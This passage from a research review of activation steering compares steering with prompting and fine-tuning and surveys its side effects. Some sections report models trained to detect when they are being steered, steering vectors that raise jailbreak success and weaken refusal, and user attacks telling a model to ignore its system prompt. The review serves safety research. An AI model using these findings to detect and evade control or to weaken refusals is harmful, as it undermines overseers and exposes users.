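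One reply described a rival method, AntiPaSTO, which uses gradient descent to learn a change based on the structure of the model's weights. Its developer tested it on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit. This is some evidence that the problem lies with simple vectors, but the developer was not steering towards false facts and had not yet tried larger models.

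### Models that recover from steering

Larger models might also resist steering by detecting errors in their own text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested this by asking models to explain everyday and technical topics while boosting an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every token. In one case, the experimenters asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

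Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in three Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

Off-topic text alone can trigger the restart, so the model does not need to detect the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered Llama continue from the beginning of one of its own off-topic answers, it tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than under steering, and nearly all of these attempts succeeded. It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. When steering continued, text following a natural correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length and 8.7 with no such passage.

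This is weak evidence that larger models are more resistant to steering. Only one model recovered at a notable rate, and McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of its size from that of its design or training. They also steered it at a relatively earlier layer than the others. Even in this model, more than 96% of steered responses showed no successful restart, although the count excludes recoveries without an explicit phrase such as "wait". Instructing the model to stop and get back on track whenever its answer drifts raised the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%.

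### Models that detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to report when they were being steered. They fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on 500 concepts, sometimes adding a concept's vector to the activations and sometimes not, then tested them on 121 new concepts. Before this training, the models reported the steering at most 8% of the time. Afterwards, Qwen 2.5 32B reported it 95.5% of the time and named the concept 71.2% of the time, with no false alarms. An earlier test on Anthropic's Claude models, which had no such training, found that they did not detect steering reliably.

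In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the larger model learned to detect steering better. Llama 3 70B reached 87%, compared with 43% for the 8B version, and the larger Qwen 2.5 reached 95.5%, compared with 85.5% for the smaller one. But Gemma 2 9B reached 91%, higher than Llama 3 70B. Gemma detected vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as a difference-of-means vector, but almost none of those made by methods that gave very different directions.

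Learning to detect steering did not help the models resist it. On the 150 factual questions, all five models gave the wrong answer they were steered toward more often after the training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because the models had often produced nonsense under strong steering before the training, but afterward stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The fine-tuning also weakened the models in other ways, so this experiment doesn't rule out that a model might learn to resist through different training.

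### Tests on a 2026 model

Llama 3.3 70B, which recovered most often from irrelevant steering, still responds well to more useful steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes tests of three steering methods on this model and Qwen3.6-27B, in which a malicious system prompt encouraged dishonest or dismissive answers. All three methods restored the intended behaviour in both models, and the effect lasted over several turns of conversation. Here steering pushed the models back towards the behaviour their developers had trained, which is probably easier than making them state a false fact.

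The settings did not carry over between Llama and Qwen. The best layers were between 23 and 32 of Llama's 80 (29% to 40% of the way up), but layer 32 of Qwen's 64 (halfway up). A developer who moves to a new model will probably need to search for the best layer again, even when the method works. A new version of the same model may also need new tests, as Turner found with Gemini.

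## Does steering beat prompting and fine-tuning?

The Google DeepMind project that made Turner less optimistic about steering compared it with prompting and fine-tuning on two versions of Gemini.

Turner and Kurzeja tried to make Gemini more truthful by training a steering vector on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, using the method of Cao and colleagues. They compared it with many-shot prompting, which put all 256 questions and their answers in the prompt, and with LoRA fine-tuning on the same questions.

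On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy on other TruthfulQA questions by 16 percentage points. Many-shot prompting raised it by only about 4 points, from 74.6% to 78.8%. LoRA fine-tuning raised it by 17.8 points, so steering did not beat fine-tuning even on this version. Adding the vector to the LoRA model brought the total gain to 19 points, but the extra improvement was smaller than its standard error.

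Other early results were also encouraging. One training step on a single question added more than 10 points. A Gemini judge preferred the steered model's free-text answers 56.6% of the time. An internal client at Google with a separate use in mind strongly preferred steered models to models with a system prompt.

On the second version, the vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but many-shot prompting now reached 95%, and LoRA reached at least that. The 2.4-point gap between steering and prompting is only about six of the 256 validation questions, so the result is weak evidence that prompting was better, but much stronger evidence that steering had lost its 12-point lead.

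Combining the vector with LoRA also no longer helped, and training on a single question no longer gave a significant gain. LoRA gained 13 points from 16 examples, which weakened the claim that steering needs less data. When the researchers rated free-text answers without knowing which model wrote them, they rated the steered answers slightly worse. The internal client now strongly preferred the system prompt, and the team ended the project.

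Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version of the model had been poor at learning from examples in its prompt. The vector's advantage in the early comparison was therefore due as much to this weakness as to the vector itself.

One early success came from reversed answer labels. A vector trained on TruthfulQA had appeared to raise accuracy from 25% to 56% on part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a made-up answer. This seemed to show that the vector made the model more truthful in general. With correct labels, the vectors at best left performance unchanged. The researchers also decided that both datasets were poor in their multiple-choice form, so even the gains on TruthfulQA might have come from simple patterns in the questions.

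They published a list of what they should have done differently:

- They should have read a representative sample of every dataset and consistently checked that the answers marked correct made sense.
- They should have tested long answers sooner, which would have revealed some of the negative results earlier.
- They should have tested their software automatically from the start. Faults in the systems they relied on cost several days and compromised some results.
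- They needed larger test sets, because 256 questions gave noisy results.
- They should have generated the data separately from analysing it. Because they had not, they could not later plot the full many-shot results for the first version, which was the comparison most favourable to steering.

### AxBench

The Gemini project mostly tested one behaviour, while *AxBench* (2025) covers 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees". The task is to make a model work each concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The concepts come from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which contain it.

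The test uses ten new instructions per concept, five for choosing the steering strength and five for scoring the method. GPT-4o-mini rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on concept, relevance and fluency, the three ratings that Yang and colleagues later adopted. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

Five people also rated 30 responses each. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, compared with 0.57 between one person and another. So the judge is about as reliable as a human rater on this task, but human raters don't agree very closely.

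These are the average scores over two layers in each model:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Another language model wrote the prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples, so the prompts were not simple templates. Full fine-tuning was closer to prompting than the table suggests, because prompting averaged only 0.71 on the 2B model. Sparse autoencoders scored very low, with an average of 0.165. Since no response can score between 0 and 1, at least five in six of their responses scored zero.

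Whether fine-tuning beat steering depends on what you call LoReFT. It leaves the weights alone and replaces the activation h at some of the prompt's tokens with

h + (hW₁ + b − hW₂)W₂ᵀ

where W₁, W₂ and b are learned. The term hW₂ is the part of h that lies in a small subspace, here with four dimensions, and LoReFT swaps it for a new value, hW₁ + b, that depends on h. Some researchers group this with fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues group it with steering. If it counts as steering, then the best steering method in AxBench already beat LoRA. Prompting beat them both.

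Sparse autoencoders may have done badly partly because the experimenters used the wrong features. AxBench chose features by automatic descriptions, which a language model writes from the texts that activate each feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that these texts are a poor guide to what a feature does when the experimenter increases it. Choosing features by their influence on the model's output closed most of the gap with the simple baselines.

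Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features using users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched each feature to the tag it predicted best, removed features with little influence on the output and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score but not to prompting. This was an easier test, because it covered only concepts for which they had found a good feature, and they tuned the steering strength separately for each one.

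Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that the comparison with prompting may be unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Prompting is still the right comparison for someone who just wants the model to mention baseball. The comparison is less informative about behaviour that is hard to describe in words or that the model tends to avoid, and AxBench contains little of either.

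A steering method can also score well on AxBench while damaging the text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a test on 50 AxBench concepts that required minimum ratings for fluency and relevance. With a minimum of 1.0, every method lost less than a tenth of its advantage over the unsteered model. Above 1.2, the losses rose sharply, and the methods with the strongest effects lost the most.

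### Attempts to close the gap

The low scores led to a series of new steering methods, several of them from researchers who had worked on AxBench.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* describes RePS, which changes the training objective. The method of Cao and colleagues discourages large departures from the unsteered model's probabilities, which makes it harder to produce responses the model would almost never write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. On AxBench, vectors trained with Cao and colleagues' method scored 0.17 to 0.22, no better on average than the difference of means.

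RePS drops this restraint. Let T be a response that contains the concept and O an ordinary response, with lengths |T| and |O| in tokens. When the vector is added, training tries to increase

D = (β/|T|) log p(T) − (1/|O|) log p(O)

where both probabilities come from the steered model. The weight β is log p(O) − log p(T) in the *unsteered* model, or 1 if that is larger. So the less likely the model was to write T on its own, the more T counts. A second term reverses the roles of T and O and removes the vector's direction from the activations instead of adding it, which teaches the same vector to suppress the concept.

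With this objective, a single vector scored 0.606 in Gemma 2 2B at layer 20, where prompting scored 0.731. In the 9B model the scores were 0.892 and 1.075. In two larger and newer models, tested on 100 concepts, the vector scored 1.230 against 1.486 for prompting (Gemma 3 12B) and 1.269 against 1.547 (Gemma 3 27B). The vector therefore reached 82% or 83% of the prompting score in all four models, but this ratio depends on the layer and the concepts used with it. At layer 10 of the 2B model the vector beat prompting, by 0.756 to 0.698, and at layer 31 of the 9B model it reached only 58% of the prompting score.

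LoRA trained with the same objective beat prompting in the 2B model but did much worse in the larger ones, scoring 0.982 in the 27B model. A steering vector with far fewer trained parameters beat LoRA there. According to the paper, a longer search for good settings might have helped LoRA.

In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) removed the need to train a separate vector for every concept. They trained a second network, a copy of Gemma without its last layers, to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. In the best version, this network also takes the main model's activations on the user's prompt as input, so each prompt gets its own vector. They trained it on about 16,000 concepts.

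On concepts from its training, HyperSteer scored 0.742 in the 2B model and 1.091 in the 9B model, just ahead of prompting at 0.731 and 1.075. On new concepts it scored 0.608 and 0.934, well behind prompting at 0.762 and 1.091. The result on new concepts matters more to someone who wants to steer by description, because a prompt needs no training on the concept. Scores on new concepts kept rising with the number of training concepts, but each further gain of the same size took several times as many. When the second network did not receive the user's prompt, scores on new concepts fell to 0.373 and 0.633. Much of HyperSteer's success therefore came from fitting the vector to the prompt, which isn't possible with a fixed steering vector.

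In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and tried to copy the effect. They had a model write a response under an instruction such as "be sycophantic", then ran the same response through the model without the instruction. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives the instruction's effect on each token. The effect was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector applies the same push at every token.

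Their method replaces h with

h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

where z is the steering vector, α is an overall strength, and w and b are learned. The middle factor decides from the activation itself how hard to push at that token, and at many tokens it can be zero. Training adjusts z, w and b so that the steered activations match those the prompt produced. In the benchmarks where the model wrote its own training responses, they used mainly those in which the prompt had worked, so the copy could in principle do better than the original.

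The version that acts at every layer, A-PSR, scored 0.871 in the 2B model and 1.120 in the 9B model on AxBench, ahead of prompting in both. It led because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, though in the 2B model they were noticeably less relevant. The uneven steering explains only part of this result, because fixed vectors at every layer, trained to imitate the prompt in the same way, scored 0.783 and 1.053.

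Heyman and Vandeputte also compared methods on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), at the steering strength where the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. In Qwen2.5 7B, A-PSR scored 83.9 out of 100 for the trait and prompting scored 71.6. In two Llama models, A-PSR led by about one point. Difference of means, the simplest and most widely used kind of steering, scored 35 or less in all three models, far below prompting, even though these are broad traits that usually steer well.

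Prompting beat steering on format instructions in two of the four models tested, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3 mini. Gemma followed 85.7% of the instructions when prompted and 71.9% with the best steering method. Five of the twelve kinds of instruction contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write. A prompt can include that detail, but a single vector for each kind of instruction can't specify it. With those five kinds excluded, A-PSR beat prompting in three of the four models.

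*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes FLAS, which moves activations along a learned curved path in several small steps. It scored 1.015 and 1.113 on AxBench concepts that were not in its training data, which would put it ahead of prompting without any concept-specific work.

### SteerScope

By mid-2026, several steering methods had beaten prompting on AxBench. Yang and colleagues tested whether steering still leads when more kinds of damage are measured. Their test suite, SteerScope, applies 15 measures to 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Four of the methods are baselines: two kinds of prompting, LoRA, and full fine-tuning.

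One measure is the strength of the effect, given by AxBench's 0-to-2 rating for the concept. Eleven measure side effects on, among other things, relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data the method needs and how much the result depends on which examples it gets.

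The experimenters combined the eleven side effects into one number. For each measure, they divided the drop from the unsteered model by the length of the scale, so a fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 counts as 0.1. They reversed measures such as bias, where lower is better. The combined side effect is the plain average of the eleven drops.

Any steering method that had a stronger effect than the prompts written for each concept also had larger combined side effects. At its best strength, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model. Its combined side effects, measured as the average drop across the eleven measures as a share of their range, were 11% and 12%.

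A separate part of the study reports how the three AxBench ratings changed for 50 concepts on English instructions. A language model generates the "written" prompts, while the "fixed" prompt is an instruction to include the concept even if doing so makes no sense.

| Model | Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
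| 2B | Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 2B | LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 2B | Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 9B | Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 9B | Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| 9B | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 9B | Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |

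By the combined score in the last column, A-PSR beats prompting and LoRA in both models, which agrees with Heyman and Vandeputte. The difference of means does worse than the written prompt in every column. FLAS, with combined gains of 0.62 and 0.85, did not repeat its lead over prompting here.

In the 9B model, A-PSR lowered relevance by about 10% of the range and fluency by 5%. If the average loss over eleven measures is 12%, most of the damage must be in the nine that AxBench leaves out. This explains how a method can win on AxBench and still appear damaging in SteerScope.

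A-PSR has a stronger effect than prompting but does more damage, so neither is better on both counts. A developer who needs the concept in nearly every answer might accept the damage. Making the prompt more forceful isn't enough to match A-PSR. In the 9B model, the fixed prompt had a slightly stronger effect than A-PSR but reduced relevance two and a half times as much. In the 2B model, its effect was much weaker.

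Weighting the eleven side effects equally is arbitrary, since few developers care equally about mathematics and social bias. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method at any strength had both a stronger effect and smaller side effects than the written prompt. When the random weights were concentrated on a few measures, the figure was 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model, so a developer who cares about only one or two measures may find a steering method with a stronger effect and smaller side effects than the prompt.

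Prompting also needed less data. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR's combined gain was 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.91 in the 9B model, below the written prompt's 0.79 and 1.06. This weakens the argument that steering suits developers with few examples, at least for the methods strong enough to compete with prompting. The difference of means gets most of its effect from little data, but its full effect is much smaller than that of the stronger methods.

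The vectors came from English examples, but the experimenters also tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The written prompt kept 100% of its combined gain in the 2B model and 95% in the 9B model, A-PSR kept 92% and 96%, and the difference of means kept 46% and 88%.

SteerScope is a limited guide to current models because it tested only two small models from 2024. Every method that steers at a single layer used layer 20, which is 77% of the way up the 2B model but only 48% of the way up the 9B one, so some methods might have done better at a different layer. This doesn't affect A-PSR, which acts at every layer. HyperSteer had 500 training concepts instead of 16,000 and a network of four layers instead of up to 20, which probably explains some of its weaker results. SteerScope tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts because of its cost.

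The available evidence suggests that steering does not compare better with prompting in larger, newer models. In the Gemini project, better prompting removed the vector's lead, and in the Gemma 3 models the RePS vector stayed proportionally about as far behind prompting as in the older ones. But none of these studies tested A-PSR, the strongest method, on a model larger than 9 billion parameters.

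### Where steering still has an advantage

Yang and colleagues reply that steering remains useful because a developer can adjust its strength and get stronger effects than their written prompts produced. The table supports the claim about stronger effects for A-PSR. The benefit of adjustable strength is harder to judge, because they tried up to 14 strengths for each steering method but only one form of each kind of prompt. A developer can also adjust a prompt by asking for a concept "briefly" or "in every sentence", and the study did not measure how much control such wording gives.

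Steering may also be worth adding to a prompt where it can't replace one. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a single-layer version of their method to the prompt on the format instructions, the share of instructions the model followed rose from 72.5% to 89.8% in Phi-3 mini, from 61.8% to 85.5% in Mistral 7B and from 85.7% to 93.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell by six points in Mistral and by less in the others. The Gemini team had found that a similar combination, steering with LoRA, can stop helping when the model improves. The format results include no fine-tuned model, so LoRA plus a prompt might have gained as much.

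Steering's advantage over prompting is clearest when a user tries to defeat the developer's instructions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports that, in every model, prompting was better than the RePS vector at keeping a concept out of the answer, but the result reversed when the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt. On 20 rules of the kind a developer might set, the vector scored 0.734 out of 2 in Gemma 3 27B. A system prompt scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after. Larger models were easier to attack this way because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

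In a different attack, the user filled the prompt with examples of the model breaking the rule. The vector did much better than a system prompt placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it. The model was more likely to reveal the system prompt when it came after the message.

These attacks give some support to the argument in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* that steering can work where a model won't follow instructions. But the evidence covers only a cooperative model facing a hostile user, which is a different problem from a deceptive model. The experimenters also did not try the attacks on a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which might have held up just as well.

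## What else changes when a model is steered?

In SteerScope, the strongest steering methods did more damage than a well-written prompt, on average across eleven side effects. A developer can't tell from this average which abilities suffer, or whether a vector made for one behaviour also changes others that nobody thought to test.

### Why one vector has several effects

A steering vector may also point partly toward or away from other behaviours. Suppose a sycophancy vector of length 10 has a cosine similarity of −0.2 with the direction for refusal. Each unit of steering strength then moves the activations 2 units away from refusal, so the model becomes more sycophantic and less likely to refuse.

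Raj tested how well such overlap predicts side effects by adding the vector for each of seven behaviours and measuring the other six. Over 1,176 measurements in four models, the similarity between two vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of adding one on the other's behaviour. The correlation with the size of the effect, regardless of its direction, was 0.04. Overlap is therefore part of the explanation, but a developer can't rely on it to predict which side effects will be large.

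Steering can also push activations outside the range that occurred in training. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) says this makes damage unsurprising, and Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) suggests that the resulting internal states may be "ungrammatical" to the model. Raj's results fit this explanation. The longer the added vector was relative to the residual stream, the worse the model became at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text (rank correlation 0.82).

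Finally, most methods add the vector at many tokens, including tokens where the behaviour isn't relevant. A power-seeking vector, for example, changes the activations even while the model copies a price from a maths problem. In its experiments, Anthropic applied the vector to the tokens of the user's question as well as the answer, so the model may have interpreted the question differently.

### Damage to ability and fluency

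Early papers mostly checked for damage with multiple-choice exams. Stickland and colleagues instead used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions on topics such as role-play, maths and coding. In Llama 2 7B Chat, vectors strong enough to make the model safer also made its answers worse, in some cases by about one point out of ten. Braun and colleagues cited this loss, which is comparable to the effect of halving the training computation.

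In Anthropic's study from the same year, researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on two knowledge tests held up fairly well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range.

Even within this range, some features changed answers on unrelated subjects. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the score for gender bias by 10% and the score for age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a feature about immigration. As in AxBench, the researchers had chosen features by the texts that activate them.

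Some side effects were beneficial. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias on all nine dimensions tested, including by 17% for age, without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. Off-target effects may not be unique to steering, since a small preliminary test found comparable ones when the researchers changed the prompt instead.

Goodfire's Auto Steer, a commercial tool, did much worse. It takes a request such as "be funny" and automatically chooses which sparse autoencoder features to steer and how strongly. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tried 14 such requests on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and asked the models to reason before answering. A language model rated each response for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

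| Model | Method | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
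| Llama 3.3 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

How much accuracy fell depended on the requested style. The smaller model's accuracy was 60.8% when Auto Steer made its responses concise, 32.2% when humorous, and 24.7% when educational. Part of the loss may come from responses that didn't finish properly, because a response without an answer in the required format counted as wrong.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. But the prompt barely changed the larger model's average behaviour score, so it is unsurprising that prompting did that model no harm. They also tested steering only at the strengths Auto Steer chose, and weaker steering might have done less harm.

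The method used to make the vector also affects how much steering changes a model's general abilities. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of vector on eight behaviours. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the difference-of-means vector changed average accuracy by at most one percentage point on each of four general tests. A second kind of vector follows the direction along which the differences between paired examples vary most. It lowered accuracy by 20 points on reading comprehension, 16 on elementary science and 14 on MMLU, and raised it by 4 on a set of language tasks. It also controlled behaviour less well on questions about hallucination, where it lowered the average probability of the target answer from 0.59 to 0.36, while the difference of means raised it to 0.78. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the second vector's largest loss on any general test was about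 4 points.

To pass the whole benchmark, a method must control the behaviour, reduce general accuracy by no more than 2 points, and keep working when the prompt changes. Ding and colleagues report the full results for two methods that steered refusal in four models. Difference of means met the accuracy requirement in all four models, but neither method met the control requirement in any. The results on changed prompts are harder to interpret because the most damaging change was writing the question in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and models this small may be unable to decode it even without steering.

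On some tests, difference-of-means steering at moderate strength appears to do almost no damage to a model's other abilities, as Panickssery and colleagues found. Raj's experiments show how damage can appear outside those tests. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strongest steering effect that kept the performance loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a limit, then repeated the measurements on new questions.

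With a limit of one percentage point, Raj found no usable steering strength in 32 of the 56 cases. Steering still had its effect and stayed within the limit on new questions in only 9 of the other 24. With a limit of three points, it did both in 40 of 55 cases, and a limit of five points added only three more. Raj required the whole margin of error to fall within the limit, so small samples may explain some of the failures at the one-point limit.

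Raj then tested the settings chosen under the three-point limit on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy fell by 10 points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on the other tests. Each test used only 64 questions, so just 14 of the 56 losses were large enough to distinguish from chance individually. Steering has many more chances to cause an error in a worked solution than in a choice between fixed answers.

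Long answers also caused trouble in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they reply. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that difference-of-means steering raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, in 9 of 12 tests. It also produced significantly more incoherent or wrongly formatted responses than the paper's own method. When the comparison was limited to settings where fewer than 10% of responses had these faults, the two methods had similarly strong effects.

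### Changes in safety

A model can keep its general knowledge and still become less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* describes an audit of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The experimenters made difference-of-means vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy and short-sightedness, avoiding traits explicitly about refusal. They then measured how often the steered models complied with harmful requests.

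Steering alone usually changed the rate of compliance with harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests also contained simple, well-known jailbreak wording, some vectors raised the rate by more than 30 points. Across all tests, the largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. Sycophancy vectors generally made models more compliant, while a vector for cooperating with other AI systems made them less compliant. One vector that reduced harmful compliance also made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

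In this audit, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction strongly predicted its side effect on compliance. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 under one type of jailbreak. That is far stronger than the 0.29 in Raj's experiments, although each correlation in the audit rests on only nine vectors. The refusal direction may also measure refusal better than Raj's vectors measured their target behaviours, since the experimenters chose it from many candidates for how well it controlled refusal.

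To test whether the overlap caused the problem, the experimenters removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in compliance by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models and by 11% in the smallest. They suggest that the rest of the side effect remained because refusal depends on more than one direction, or because later layers rebuild the removed part.

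They also report that general ability hardly changed, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy on MMLU fell by up to 8.5 points. The largest change in any model, 12.3 points in Qwen 2.5 7B, was an improvement. Gemma 7B scored 22% before steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could hardly have detected any damage. On a second test, of factual recall, all four Qwen models scored the same to one decimal place with and without steering, which would be very unlikely if the vector was changing their activations. The two largest Qwen models do support the claim, since they lost at most 3.2 points on MMLU while their safety changed a great deal.

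Steering a model toward useful behavior can also weaken its refusal of harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes vectors made from harmless data to improve a model's compliance with ordinary requests or to make it answer in the JSON data format. These vectors made jailbreaks substantially more successful because the model became less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that vectors for harmless concepts weakened refusal. A developer who steers a model for a harmless purpose therefore still needs to repeat its safety tests.

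The widest survey of these effects is Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, with the aim of reducing hallucination, reducing bias or, as a test of safety, increasing compliance with harmful requests. Each time, they measured the change on all the other datasets, out of 17 in total, and combined the changes as

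E = √( mean of (steered score − unsteered score)² )

Because of the squaring, an unintended improvement raises E as much as an equally large unintended loss, so E measures how much else changed rather than how much harm steering did.

Moral and political judgements changed most, along with social behaviours such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep chatting. In the worst case, a social behaviour got worse by 76%. Reasoning changed least, with E below 2% whatever the target. Raj may have found losses in maths where Siu and colleagues found little change in reasoning because Siu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and had already rejected vectors that strongly affected ordinary prompts.

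The direction of a side effect was often hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Vectors that made models comply with harmful requests did not always make them more biased, and they made two models less likely to distort an opinion when rephrasing it.

### Steering only when it is needed

The simplest precaution against side effects is to reject steering vectors that disturb the model's predictions on ordinary text. Siu and colleagues did this by comparing next-token probabilities with and without steering on everyday instructions. Without this check, side effects increased in most cases and often more than doubled. But steering for harmful compliance and hallucination was at least as effective without the check, so the precaution can make steering somewhat less effective.

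Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering, the remedy that Turner and Kurzeja had proposed. The version they tested uses the model's activations to decide whether to add the vector. For harmful compliance, it was as effective as steering every input without the check, and its side effects were almost as small as those of steering with the check. For hallucination, it was generally more effective than steering with or without the check, and its side effects were slightly larger than those of steering with the check.

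Conditional steering did badly on bias, probably because the test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the condition, so the steering switched on too often. It also failed in one hallucination experiment, where Llama became more biased and complied with some harmful requests. Conditional steering limits how many inputs the vector affects, but it doesn't reduce the side effects on those inputs.

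Steering only on suspicious prompts requires a reliable way to recognise them. Stickland and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat to separate suspicious prompts from harmless ones. Classifiers on the early layers did poorly. They chose layer 20 of 32 because it was the earliest layer they tried where the classifier recognised harmless MT-Bench questions clearly better than chance, with an accuracy above 60%. If accuracy were close to 60%, the system would steer many harmless requests by mistake. They also tried using a separate safety model as the classifier, which roughly doubled the memory needed.

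### Training the model to tolerate steering

Because a classifier makes mistakes, Stickland and colleagues also tried to make mistaken steering less harmful. Their method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes the model with LoRA while adding randomly chosen steering vectors. On ordinary prompts x, training minimises the average of

KL( p_v(x) ‖ p(x) )

where p_v(x) is the distribution of next tokens from the model in training with vector v added, and p(x) is the distribution from the original model without steering. The KL divergence is zero when the two are identical, so the model learns to answer ordinary questions as if nobody had steered it.

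This could have made steering ineffective, but it still worked on jailbreaks, probably because they look so different from the ordinary questions in the training data. The best version reduced successful jailbreaks by 44% compared with the original model and lowered the MT-Bench score by only 1.5%. When steered with a vector against sycophancy on questions where the user suggested an answer, the same trained model followed the suggestion less often and was right more often than the original model at the same steering strength.

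Stickland and colleagues tested the method on only one model, from 2023. Like preventative steering, it changes the model's weights, although one round of training can work for several vectors.

### Protecting attention

Steering may damage reasoning by making the model look at the wrong part of the prompt. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in a form of steering that changes attention directly. In an attention head, the current token has a vector called a query, and each token it can attend to has a vector called a key. The head gives more attention to tokens whose keys match the query. Adding a steering vector r to the query at strength λ changes the score of token j by

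λ(r·kⱼ) / √d

where kⱼ is that token's key and d is the length of the vectors. If this change were the same for every token, attention would stay as it was, because only the differences between scores matter. Usually it isn't the same, so attention moves.

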